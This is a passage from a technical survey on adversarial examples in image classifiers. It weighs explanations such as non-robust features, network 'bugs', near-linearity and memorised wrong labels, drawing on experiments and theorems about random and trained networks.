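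Ordinary examples still produced the target class 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the non-transferring ones. The attacked network again classified 85.7% of the non-transferring examples correctly. The non-transferring perturbations depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, which a rotation of a degree or two can disrupt.

The test result is consistent with the claim that bugs carry no data pattern, but there may be another explanation. The altered attack must balance two opposing terms, so the examples it produces may lie only just inside the target class, where almost any disturbance would push them out. Comparing examples that the network misclassifies with equal confidence would distinguish between the two explanations.

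### A training method that removes bugs

If bugs sit in narrow dips of the loss, as the plots by Crawford and colleagues suggest, a training method that penalises sharpness should make them rarer. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method, although it measures sharpness with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed it to improve accuracy on new data. Apart from a penalty on large weights, it minimises

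$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon),$$

the worst training loss anywhere within a distance ρ of the current weights w. (This ρ is a radius and has nothing to do with the ρ in the score.) Each update has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill along it.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

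Two valleys for a single weight w might have losses 50w² and 0.5w². Both reach zero at w = 0, so ordinary training does not favour either. Within ρ = 0.1 of that point, the highest losses are 0.5 and 0.005, so SAM favours the wide valley. On CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues used SAM to reduce the test error of a large network from 2.2% to 1.6%.

SAM also makes networks somewhat harder to attack. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack under an L2 bound of 32/255, about 0.125. Accuracy under attack was 31.7% after ordinary training and 51.8% after SAM with ρ = 0.4, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 94.5%. Adversarial training reached 79.5% or 84.8% under attack, depending on the norm, but lowered clean accuracy to 84.5% or 89.2%. The paper's most striking gain, from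 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, is measured against training with the Adam optimiser, whereas plain stochastic gradient descent reached 11.4%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to more robust features. Changing either a layer's input x or the weight matrix W that multiplies it shifts the layer's output, so a network that tolerates one change should partly tolerate the other. They support this with a linear classifier that has one robust feature and many weak, fragile ones, each shifted by a small amount η towards the class. Adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by η/(η − ε), which is 2 when ε is half of η. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3, where ε now limits the change to the weights, so the increase is 0.7% at ε = 0.1. The model gives the direction of the effect but hardly accounts for a gain of 20 points, and they acknowledge that it does not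 apply directly to deep networks.

Crawford and colleagues instead propose that SAM removes bugs but leaves the data features as fragile as before. On their ResNet50, 9.2% of successful attacks at ε = 1/255 scored below 0.05 after SAM training, compared with 51.4% after ordinary training. At 3/255, the shares were 8.0% and 32.3%. On SVHN, the share after SAM training was 0.0% at every ε they tested.

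Assuming the SAM network was about as accurate on clean images as the ordinary one, bugs fell from about 14% to 1.4% of the test set at 1/255. Accuracy under attack rose by almost exactly as many points, from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 3/255, bugs again fell sharply, but accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, because PGD could now reverse data patterns on most of the same images.

To test the features directly, they looked for the smallest perturbation that fools a network when its direction is computed only from the gradients of the other four. Such a perturbation should have to use what the networks share. Its average L∞ size was 0.013 (about 3.3/255) with either ordinary training or SAM, and 0.051 with adversarial training. On SVHN, the SAM network needed slightly smaller perturbations than the ordinary one (0.019 compared with 0.021).

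This counts against the explanation from robust features, but the measured size also depends on how well the four networks' gradients suit the attacked network. SAM seems to improve that fit. *Going Further* (2023) reports that perturbations made on SAM-trained networks succeed more often against other models than those made on ordinarily trained networks, even where strong SAM lowers accuracy on clean images. Stronger weight decay, another regularization method, makes transfer worse. Transfer should improve if SAM removes bugs. But better transfer could also hide a modest gain in feature robustness, because an attack that transfers more efficiently needs a smaller perturbation.

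### Why filtered images give little protection

Networks trained normally on the filtered dataset of Ilyas and colleagues are much less robust than adversarially trained networks. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, at a perturbation size of 8/255, the normally trained network had an accuracy of 2.0% and the adversarially trained network 61.6%. Bugs could explain this gap if filtering removed the fragile patterns from the images but did not prevent blind spots in the weights. Most successful attacks on the normally trained network would then exploit bugs.

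At 8/255, only 6.4% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.05. The others clearly affected the four comparison networks, so Crawford and colleagues infer that the new network had again learned non-robust features. As a check, they used this network to filter the photographs a second time. Judged by eye, the images looked like those obtained with an ordinary network. They explain that a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones. An image that preserves the robust feature also preserves the fragile ones, and a network trained in the ordinary way can use the fragile ones alone.

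The inference assumes that any weakness shared by several networks comes from the data. If ordinary training gave all of them the same weakness regardless of the images used, the scores would look the same.

### What failure to transfer can establish

The score measures agreement between networks, so using it to measure data patterns assumes that networks trained alike learn the same patterns. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) give reason to doubt this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They perturbed each image to make one network classify it as one randomly chosen class and another network classify it as a second. This worked for over 90% of CIFAR-10 images.

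They then trained new networks on these images, labelled with the wrong class chosen by either the first network or the second. Even for a pair of ResNet-18s that started from the same weights, the new networks classified between 50.1% and 59.2% of clean images correctly with either set of labels. The perturbations therefore carried patterns of both classes, and each attacked network had responded mainly to one of them. Because the targets were random, robust features could have helped somewhat, as in the original relabelling experiment, but accuracies this far above 10% are hard to explain by that alone.

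Networks of different kinds can diverge further. Waseda and colleagues describe an experiment from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) that added an "exclusive or" pattern to images of digits. The pattern's two marks predict the label only in combination, so a quadratic model can use them but a linear model cannot. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues could make adversarial examples that fooled either model without fooling the other. A perturbation can therefore fail to transfer even when it uses a pattern that really predicts the label. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, so an ensemble of such networks would make even ordinary PGD perturbations look like bugs.

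Crawford and colleagues reduce this problem by giving all five networks the same design and training, but only four of them serve as comparisons. If each network has an independent 20% chance of learning some rare pattern, there is a 41% chance that none of the four learns it. With ten networks, as in Nakkiran's attack, that chance falls to 11%.

The size of a perturbation also affects whether it transfers. Waseda and colleagues found that perturbations hardly transfer when the attack is designed to find the smallest one that works. These perturbations failed even on an earlier version of the same network, saved after 80 of 100 passes through the data. At 1/255, many successful perturbations must be close to the smallest that work, so some of the 51.4% may fail to transfer because they are too small.

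The score guards against this better than a count of fooled networks would, since a pattern too weak to change the ensemble's answer should still shift its probabilities. But the softmax shrinks those shifts when the networks are very confident. If a perturbation takes the four networks from 99.99% confidence to 99%, it has moved them halfway to indecision in log-odds, yet the score is only about 0.07. Dividing by the typical distance between classes does not correct for this, because two unaltered images of different classes lie at opposite ends of the probability scale.

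The score can also err in the other direction, by counting a weakness as a data feature when networks share it for geometric reasons unrelated to any predictive pattern. The published shares are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on the number of bugs. A cut-off at 0.05 or 0.10 also divides what is probably a continuum.

Retraining is a more direct test, but Crawford and colleagues applied it only to whole sets of perturbations, from either ordinary PGD or the attack with the extra loss term. They did not retrain a network on the low-scoring PGD perturbations alone, so their results do not show whether the ones at 1/255 are as free of data patterns as the constructed bugs. One could test this by collecting those perturbations, relabeling them with random targets and training a new network on them.

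All of these perturbations also came from gradients, and a different search through the same allowed region could return another mixture.

### The reply from the features side

Engstrom and colleagues frame their dispute with Nakkiran as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit directions that are useless for classification, and a better model with less overfitting might not have them. In World 2, they exploit directions that help to classify new photographs. Nakkiran claims that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

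They grant this in their reply and add that earlier theoretical work had already derived adversarial examples from overfitting to small samples. They also regard the non-transferring perturbations as support for their account, because the attack that removed transfer also removed the learnable pattern. This strengthens the link between transfer and data patterns, but it also means that their account of transfer does not explain the non-transferring examples.

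In measurements by Crawford and colleagues, how often an ordinary attack appears to produce bugs depends on the size of the perturbation. At 8/255, only 0.1% of successful attacks scored below 0.05. This agrees with what a defender of the features view could argue, that ordinary attacks find features and that Nakkiran needed a special loss term to produce bugs. At 1/255, however, 51.4% of the same attack's successes scored below 0.05. Even if the doubts about the score reduced that figure considerably, an ordinary attack would still produce bugs more than rarely.

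This does not contradict the main thesis of Ilyas and colleagues, which was that repairing bugs would not end adversarial vulnerability. SAM comes close to testing that prediction. It removed most of the measured bugs, but PGD at 3/255 still reduced the network's accuracy to 7.5%.

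## Vulnerability from nearly linear behaviour

Some property of the model must allow a change of at most 8/255 per number to alter its answer, whether or not the perturbation carries a pattern of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas an early guess was that they are extremely nonlinear. Their argument combines a fact about weighted sums with a hypothesis about trained networks.

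### Many small changes in one weighted sum

A linear model with weights w gives an image x the score wᵀx, and a perturbation δ changes that score by wᵀδ. Under an L∞ bound, the largest change comes from moving every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the image has n numbers and the weights have an average absolute size m, the score shifts by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

The bound limits each number separately, so it does not become tighter as images get larger, while every additional number adds to the shift.

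A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each has a weight of size 0.02 in a linear score, changing one number by ε = 8/255 shifts the score by only 0.00063, but changing all of them by that amount so that their effects add up shifts it by 1.93. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.02 × 8/255 × √3072, or about 0.035, which is about 1/55 as large.

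Whether a shift of 1.93 changes the answer depends on the score of the unperturbed image. Suppose each number differs from its average by about 0.25. If these differences are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the score is typically about 0.28, and the perturbation easily reverses it. If every difference has the same sign as its weight, the score is 15.4, and the perturbation changes it by only an eighth. Real images fall in between, because training adjusts the weights to patterns in the images. A linear model is therefore vulnerable when a perturbation can match its weights much better than ordinary images do.

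Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on real data by training logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. The perturbation is just the signs of the weights multiplied by ε, and a person looking at it would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

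The perturbation may still contain a pattern from the data, since the model learned its weights from real digits. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, note that near-linearity is compatible with the explanation based on non-robust features. A nearly linear model can add up small changes in the same way whether they alter a predictive pattern or a meaningless one.

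### The hypothesis about trained networks

A deep network is not linear, so the argument applies only if the network behaves almost linearly over the distance that a perturbation covers. Goodfellow and colleagues expect this because designers prefer nearly linear components, which make networks easier to train. ReLU units are linear except where they switch on or off. Maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, are linear except where a different sum becomes the largest. Even networks built from sigmoid units usually need careful tuning to keep most units in the nearly straight middle of their S-shaped curve.

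Their main experimental evidence is that FGSM works even though it takes a single step, and so relies on the gradient staying useful over the whole distance. With ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images, which had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

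They also moved one digit along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten class scores before the softmax. The curves were visibly made up of straight pieces, and the network kept misclassifying the digit over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets, at least along that line.

However, the success of FGSM is only indirect evidence for linearity. The step has to raise the loss enough to change the classification, which it can do even if the slope doubles or halves along the way. A more direct test would measure the slope along the path.

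In a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly nonlinear, the score for a class is high only near a particular point and falls away in every direction. FGSM with ε = 0.25 still made the network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence was 1.2% on the ones it got wrong, compared with 60.6% on unperturbed test digits. The researchers could not turn this into a better classifier, because every model they tried with enough quadratic behaviour to resist the perturbations had high error on its own training data.

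"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses the linearity hypothesis to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If trained networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, their gradients should point in similar directions and their mistakes should agree. The paper tests this by giving adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the linear classifier made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

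The gap supports the hypothesis, though they acknowledge that it does not explain every transferred error. Non-robust features would also make these models agree, since all of them learned from the same digits. Testing whether near-linearity can cause vulnerability without any learned pattern requires networks that have learned nothing.

### Why an untrained network is vulnerable

A network with random weights has no correct answers to depart from. Theorists therefore look at the sign of a single output and count a nearby input as an adversarial example if it reverses that sign. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

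$$f(x)=\frac{a_1\psi(w_1\cdot x)+\dots+a_k\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where ψ is the activation, k is the number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. For each hidden unit ℓ, the entries of the weight vector w_ℓ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and a_ℓ is +1 or −1 at random. The input has length √d, which corresponds to entries of about 1 in size. For ReLU, the vulnerability follows from four estimates.

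1. **The input to a hidden unit is of order 1.** The sum w_ℓ·x has variance ‖x‖²/d = 1.
2. **So is the output.** ReLU sets the negative half of these values to zero, so the average of ψ² is 1/2. The random signs a_ℓ make the cross terms average to zero, and the factor 1/√k cancels the growth with k. The typical size of f(x) is √(1/2), or about 0.71.
3. **So is the length of the gradient.** The gradient is the sum of a_ℓw_ℓ over the active units, divided by √k. About half the units are active, each w_ℓ has a length of about 1, and the signs are random, so the length is again about 0.71.
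4. **The required step is therefore of order 1.** If the gradient stays constant, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along it brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer step reverses its sign.

The input has length √d, so this step is only about 1/√d times as long as the input. With 3,072 inputs, that is 1.8%. For a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of that relative size would be an L2 perturbation of 0.5, the same bound that Ilyas and colleagues used in their relabelling experiment.

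The geometric reason is that the input and the gradient are nearly perpendicular. A ReLU network without constant terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so its output depends on the angle between the two vectors. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a given input and a random direction is typically about 1/√d. Per unit of length, a step along the gradient therefore changes the output much more than the input contributes to it. The same effect appeared in the weighted sum of 3,072 numbers, where random signs produced a score 55 times smaller than matching signs.

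The exact distance varies between random networks. For a wide network, f(x) is approximately Gaussian and the gradient's length hardly varies, so the ratio in step 4 is below 2 in about 95% of cases.

The last estimate assumes a constant gradient, but hidden units can switch on or off as the input moves. In a network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, a step of length 1 changes the input to each unit by roughly 0.018, so only units whose input was already very close to zero can switch. About 60 of the 10,000 do, so the path crosses about 60 boundaries between linear regions. The gradient still changes by only about a tenth of its length, because each unit contributes so little to it.

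This argument does not depend on data, because random weights determine the perturbation, so it cannot contain a pattern that predicts a label. The perturbation should also fail to transfer to a second, independently drawn network, because the gradients of the two networks are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Near-linearity therefore explains why a perturbation works on one model, but transfer requires the models to have something in common.

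### How general the result is

The direction of the step depends on the weights, because the gradient is computed from them. The rough calculation ignores this dependence, but a proof has to account for it. Four papers give such proofs under different conditions.

The first was *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), which considers ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, with the ratio of their widths going to zero as d grows. For any fixed nonzero input x, the output almost always changes sign within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, finds such a perturbation.

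Their proof doesn't require the network to be linear. It shows that the gradient stays above a minimum length everywhere near the input, because few active units switch off and the remaining weights still transmit changes in every direction. A path that keeps following a slope at least that steep must eventually bring the output to zero, even if the path has to turn.

Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step can reverse the sign of a two-layer network's output. They prove that the gradient is nearly constant at distances much smaller than √d. With a smooth activation, the gradient changes at a rate of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so a step of length 1 hardly alters it. ReLU makes the proof harder because its gradient jumps at the boundaries, and very short distances need separate estimates. A step of length at most a constant times √log(1/γ) is enough to reverse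 the sign with probability at least 1 − γ.

For ReLU, the attacker can also use the same direction, the sum of all the a_ℓw_ℓ, for every input. The slope along it is about 0.5, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the step has to be about 1.4 times as long for the same effect. This gives a simple model of the universal perturbations that researchers have found for trained networks, where one perturbation fools the network on many images.

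Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed depth. Their condition compares the narrowest layer with the widest, counting the input as a layer:

$$d_{\min}\;\ge\;c_1(\log d_{\max})^{c_2}\,\log(1/\delta).$$

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and the constants depend on the depth. The condition holds for large networks if each width is at most a fixed power of any other. The relative size of the perturbation is at most c₃√(log(1/δ)/d), where c₃ grows exponentially with depth. They attribute the adversarial examples directly to the network computing a function very close to linear.

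Montanari and Wu proved that extremely wide networks are vulnerable too, whereas all the earlier one-step results had an upper limit on width. Their two-layer theorem holds when the number of inputs and the number of hidden units both go to infinity, at any relative speed. The activation can be almost any non-constant continuous function, provided that its derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. They also proved a multi-layer version.

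Their proof uses the fact that the gradient at x depends on the first-layer weights in a limited way. Whether a unit is active depends only on w_ℓ·x, the part of the weight vector that lies along the input. Once that part is fixed, the perpendicular part is still random and independent of it, so they can calculate how the network behaves after the step. They only have to show that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, whereas the earlier one-step proofs showed this for all directions around the input.

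| Result | Layers | Activation | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | any fixed number | ReLU | each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two | ReLU | at least about d log²d, at most about exp(d^0.24) | one gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two | smooth | less than exponential in d | one gradient step |
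| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed number | ReLU | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | two | almost any continuous function | no upper limit | one gradient step |

This vulnerability does not extend to random networks of unlimited depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, where d is the input dimension and each layer has a suitable very large width, computes a nearly constant function with probability at least 0.9. All inputs of the same length then give outputs of the same sign, so no perturbation that preserves the length can reverse the sign. This happens because each random layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. By their formula, two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one wide layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. For a CIFAR-10 image, d³ is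 about 29 billion layers, so this effect does not protect any practical network.

The positive results are also asymptotic, and Bubeck and colleagues do not give values for the constants in their ReLU theorem. If the constants all equalled 1, no width would satisfy both conditions at d = 3,072 for any useful probability of success. The estimates in the previous section suggest that the effect is present at this dimension, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

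Results for networks with random weights may not hold after training. Training can increase the output for real images without increasing the gradient equally, or make the gradient change more quickly. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable, but it applies to at most about √d training examples for d-dimensional inputs, or about 55 for CIFAR-10.

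In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to distinguish even digits from odd ones, after rescaling each image vector to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. The theory for random-weight networks predicts distances of about this size, but the experiment does not establish that nearly linear behaviour was the cause, since gradient descent can also succeed when the network's function is curved.

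### Counting linear regions exactly

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that can be used to measure the linearity of a trained ReLU network by finding every linear region along a straight line between two inputs.

1. Treat the whole line as one piece.
2. At the first ReLU layer, find the points where the input to any unit crosses zero, and cut the line there.
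3. Pass each piece through to the next layer, where it is again a straight line, and cut it in the same way.
4. Continue to the output. The network is exactly affine on each remaining piece.

Suppose one unit's input goes from −1 to 3 along the line and another's goes from 2 to −2. The first crosses zero a quarter of the way along and the second halfway, so the layer divides the line into three pieces. For a fixed number of layers, the number of pieces grows at most polynomially with the layers' width. In practice most units do not switch, and the algorithm often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

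They applied it to the line between a test image and an FGSM example that the network misclassified. The line passed through many linear regions, so the two images did not lie in the same one. They then compared the number of regions per unit of distance along this line with the number along a random direction. On one of their two image datasets, the median ratio of the first number to the second was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks, with quartiles of 0.99 and 1.76. The FGSM direction usually crossed more regions than the random one, but for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more.

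Sotoudeh and Thakur refute the claim that an image and its adversarial example lie in one linear region. They conclude that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation, but the explanation does not require a single region. The original plot of class scores already showed several straight pieces. In the untrained network above, the gradient changes by only about a tenth along a path that crosses about 60 boundaries between regions.

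They recognised that a nearly constant gradient would be enough, so they measured that too. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the line, weighted each difference by the length of the line inside that region, and averaged over all images. The average relative error was over 250%. This is strong evidence against near-linearity in the sense used in the random-network proofs, which requires the gradient to change by much less than its own length.

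A weaker premise can survive even this measurement. The change in a score f along a perturbation δ is exactly

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt,$$

so only the part of the gradient that points along δ matters. Suppose the gradient at the image is (1, 0) and later becomes (1, 2.5). It has changed by 250%, but a step along the first axis still raises the score at the same rate. With thousands of inputs, there are thousands of directions in which the gradient could change without affecting the step. This weaker premise is what Montanari and Wu prove for random networks, and testing it in trained ones would require the slope along δ in each region.

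An average relative error also depends heavily on images where the initial gradient is small. If the error is the length of the difference divided by that of the initial gradient, an average of 250% implies that the gradients along the path are on average at least one and a half times as long as the initial one. The network would then become steeper along the attack. A linear estimate from the original image would identify a direction that works but would not predict how far the output moves, and FGSM can succeed with the direction alone.

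The same algorithm found up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance in robust networks trained on PGD examples, and especially in those trained with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. This was unexpected because, if linearity alone caused vulnerability, these more linear networks should be easier to fool.

The apparent contradiction arises from treating slope and curvature as the same thing. A function can be linear and almost flat near an image, so that a small perturbation barely changes its output. The distance to a wrong answer depends on the size of the gradient relative to the correct class's lead over the others, and robust training can reduce both the gradient and the curvature. Such a network must still be nonlinear somewhere because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, a linear model cannot be constant near its training points and also give different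 outputs for different points, whereas a network with a hidden layer can.

High slope is therefore a more likely cause than linearity itself. Linearity helps an attacker exploit a high slope, because a direction found with one gradient calculation stays effective over the whole step. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions make a network more robust, robustness leads to fewer regions, or something else causes both.

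### Attacks that leave the true label alone

In all of these results, the true class is either undefined or assumed to stay the same. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) instead defines the true class by a linear rule with weights w⋆, while the classifier has learned somewhat different weights ŵ. A consistent attack changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score w⋆·x unchanged, so the perturbation must be perpendicular to w⋆.

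Under an L2 bound, a consistent attack exists exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2\;\ge\;|\hat w\cdot x|,$$

where ŵ⊥ is the part of the learned weights perpendicular to the true ones. Without the restriction, the full length of ŵ would replace ŵ⊥, and the attacker would need a smaller ε.

Suppose the true class depends only on the sign of the first number, so that w⋆ points along the first axis, and the classifier has learned ŵ = (1, 0.5). The input (0.3, 0.2) has a positive true class, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.4. The shortest change that brings this score to zero is (−0.32, −0.16), with a length of 0.36. But this change moves the first number to −0.02, so the true class changes too and the result is not an adversarial example. A consistent attack may change only the second number, so it needs a length of 0.8.

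The restriction makes the attack harder in any number of dimensions, but high dimensions largely compensate for this. For Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction and a typical length of 1, the probability that a consistent L2 attack exists is

$$2\Phi\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{1-m^2}\right)-1.$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and m is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. If m is 0.99, the classifier agrees with the true rule on about 95.5% of inputs. A perturbation with 5% of the input's length can then fool it consistently on 30% of inputs when d is 3,072. When d is 150,528, as in a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, the figure rises to 99%, although the classifier agrees with the true rule just as often.

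More training data improves the alignment but does not make it perfect. If the weights have a continuous prior distribution and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of d, even the best possible estimator has some error. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore call consistent attacks irreducible under their assumptions, though some sparse or discrete rules can be recovered exactly from enough data. Errors from consistent attacks still fall faster with more data than errors from unrestricted attacks.

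In this Gaussian model, the successful perturbations are adversarial bugs. Directions perpendicular to w⋆ are statistically independent of the label, so moving along them neither adds nor removes a predictive pattern. The classifier is linear, so bugs do not require the narrow dips that Crawford and colleagues plotted around a bug in a deep network. If the inputs are correlated, however, a direction perpendicular to w⋆ may predict the label because it varies with the true score, and the same attack could then exploit a non-robust feature.

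Their definition is also stricter than the usual one because it requires the true score, not just the class, to stay the same. An image far from the true boundary could keep its class even if its score changed somewhat, so the formula gives a lower limit on how many inputs are vulnerable to perturbations that preserve the label.

The analysis suggests that a linear classifier would be more robust if it learned weights closer to the true ones, or if training penalised large weights using the norm that matches the attack. For L∞ attacks this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which also determined the shift of 1.93 for the CIFAR-10 image.

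The second remedy worked poorly when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a deep network. With an L1 penalty on its first layer, a maxout network still had more than 5% error on its training digits, even though the penalty's coefficient was only 0.0025. Smaller penalties let the network train but gave no benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the penalty overestimates how much damage a perturbation can do, because one perturbation cannot match the weights of every unit at once.

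Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained against one-step attacks remain vulnerable to attacks that recompute the gradient after each step. A low error rate under FGSM can therefore be another case of obfuscated gradients.

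## Weaknesses that only a nonlinear model can have

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to near-linearity, rejecting an earlier guess that the nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause. That guess goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They suggested that these examples might be too rare to appear in a test set yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number.

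*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no errors on a random test set. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number, and each of these is an adversarial example.

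The example proves that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still make errors next to every input. As Tanay and Griffin point out, it gives no mechanism by which training would produce such a rule. A neural network cannot compute this rule, because its scores are continuous. If a network gives an input a score of −0.5 when the correct score is positive, and its Lipschitz constant is 100, it also misclassifies every input within 0.005 of that one. Any pockets of error in a network must therefore have some volume, and a mechanism has to explain why training creates them and why they lie near ordinary images.

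### What a linear classifier cannot do

A linear classifier cannot have pockets, which are isolated patches of one class inside another. On the straight line between two inputs, its score always lies between their two scores. If it assigns both inputs to class A, it also assigns everything between them to class A, so class A cannot surround a patch of class B. The same holds when there are more than two classes.

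In a linear model with two classes, the most damaging direction under an L∞ bound is set by the signs of the weights and is the same for every input. With ten classes, each predicted class has nine such directions, one for each wrong class. A nonlinear model can have a different most damaging direction at every input.

If nonlinearity were the main cause of adversarial examples, linear classifiers should be much harder to fool. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average perturbation needed to reduce accuracy on the training digits to 0%, as a root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.062 for a linear classifier with a test error of 7.4%, and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.64%. Two linear classifiers with stronger penalties on large weights needed larger perturbations, 0.1 and 0.14, but their test errors were 9.4% and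 20%. The network was therefore about as easy to fool as the least robust linear classifier.

Tanay and Griffin object that a linear digit classifier has a milder problem than a deep network. The perturbations that fool it are visible and look like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while those that fool large photograph classifiers look like noise. Szegedy and colleagues did find a much smaller average distortion for AlexNet, about 0.0065, but the data differed as well as the model, and on the digits alone the hidden layers made almost no difference. Tanay and Griffin's explanation also does not require pockets, since a flat boundary that passes close to the data is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

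### Building a pocket around one wrong label

A nonlinear model can create a pocket by memorising a wrong label. Suppose that inputs are single numbers and that everything near 0.5 belongs to the positive class. The training set has correctly labelled examples at 0.49 and 0.51 and one example at 0.5 with the wrong label. Three ReLU units can fit all of them:

$$f(x)=1-200\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.49)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.51)\big].$$

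The expression in brackets is zero up to 0.49, rises to 0.01 at 0.5 and returns to zero at 0.51. The score f is therefore 1 everywhere except in a V-shaped dip that reaches −1 at 0.5. The sides of the dip have a slope of 200, and the score is negative between 0.495 and 0.505. The model classifies an input of 0.494 correctly but misclassifies it after an increase of slightly more than 0.001.

If the nearest correctly labelled examples are a distance r from a mislabelled one, the score must reach a slope of at least 2/r to go from 1 to −1 and back. If the score changes linearly between these examples, the error region is r wide. Closer neighbours therefore make the region narrower and the slope steeper.

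Pockets like this are common in one dimension. If a tenth of evenly spaced examples have wrong labels, the pockets cover about a tenth of the line. In d dimensions, a round pocket that reaches halfway to its neighbours fills only (1/2)^d of the ball that reaches all the way to them, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 10⁻⁹²⁵. Random sampling would never find such a pocket, as the conjecture requires. But each pocket surrounds one training image, and most test images are far from it, so memorised labels alone do not explain why almost every test image has an adversarial example nearby.

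### The black and white images again

In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, a ResNet18 that had memorised about 1,000 wrong labels among 10,000 images failed at ε = 0.01, although a rule based on brightness withstands nearly 0.9. Nakkiran reports that the effect needs both the wrong labels and the faint pixel noise in the images. Without the noise, all white images would be identical, and no function could give them different labels. He suggests that training finds the correct boundary first and that the network becomes fragile only when it later fits the wrong labels, so stopping early avoids the failure.

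He blamed the high Lipschitz constant needed to fit the wrong labels. In this dataset, a black and a white image are about 111 apart in L2 distance, so a brightness rule that scores them −1 and 1 needs a slope of only 0.018. Two white images are typically about 4.5 apart, so giving them opposite scores requires a slope of about 0.44. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel has a length of at most 0.55, so reducing a score from 1 to 0 with it requires a slope of at least 1.8, about four times the slope needed to memorise the wrong labels.

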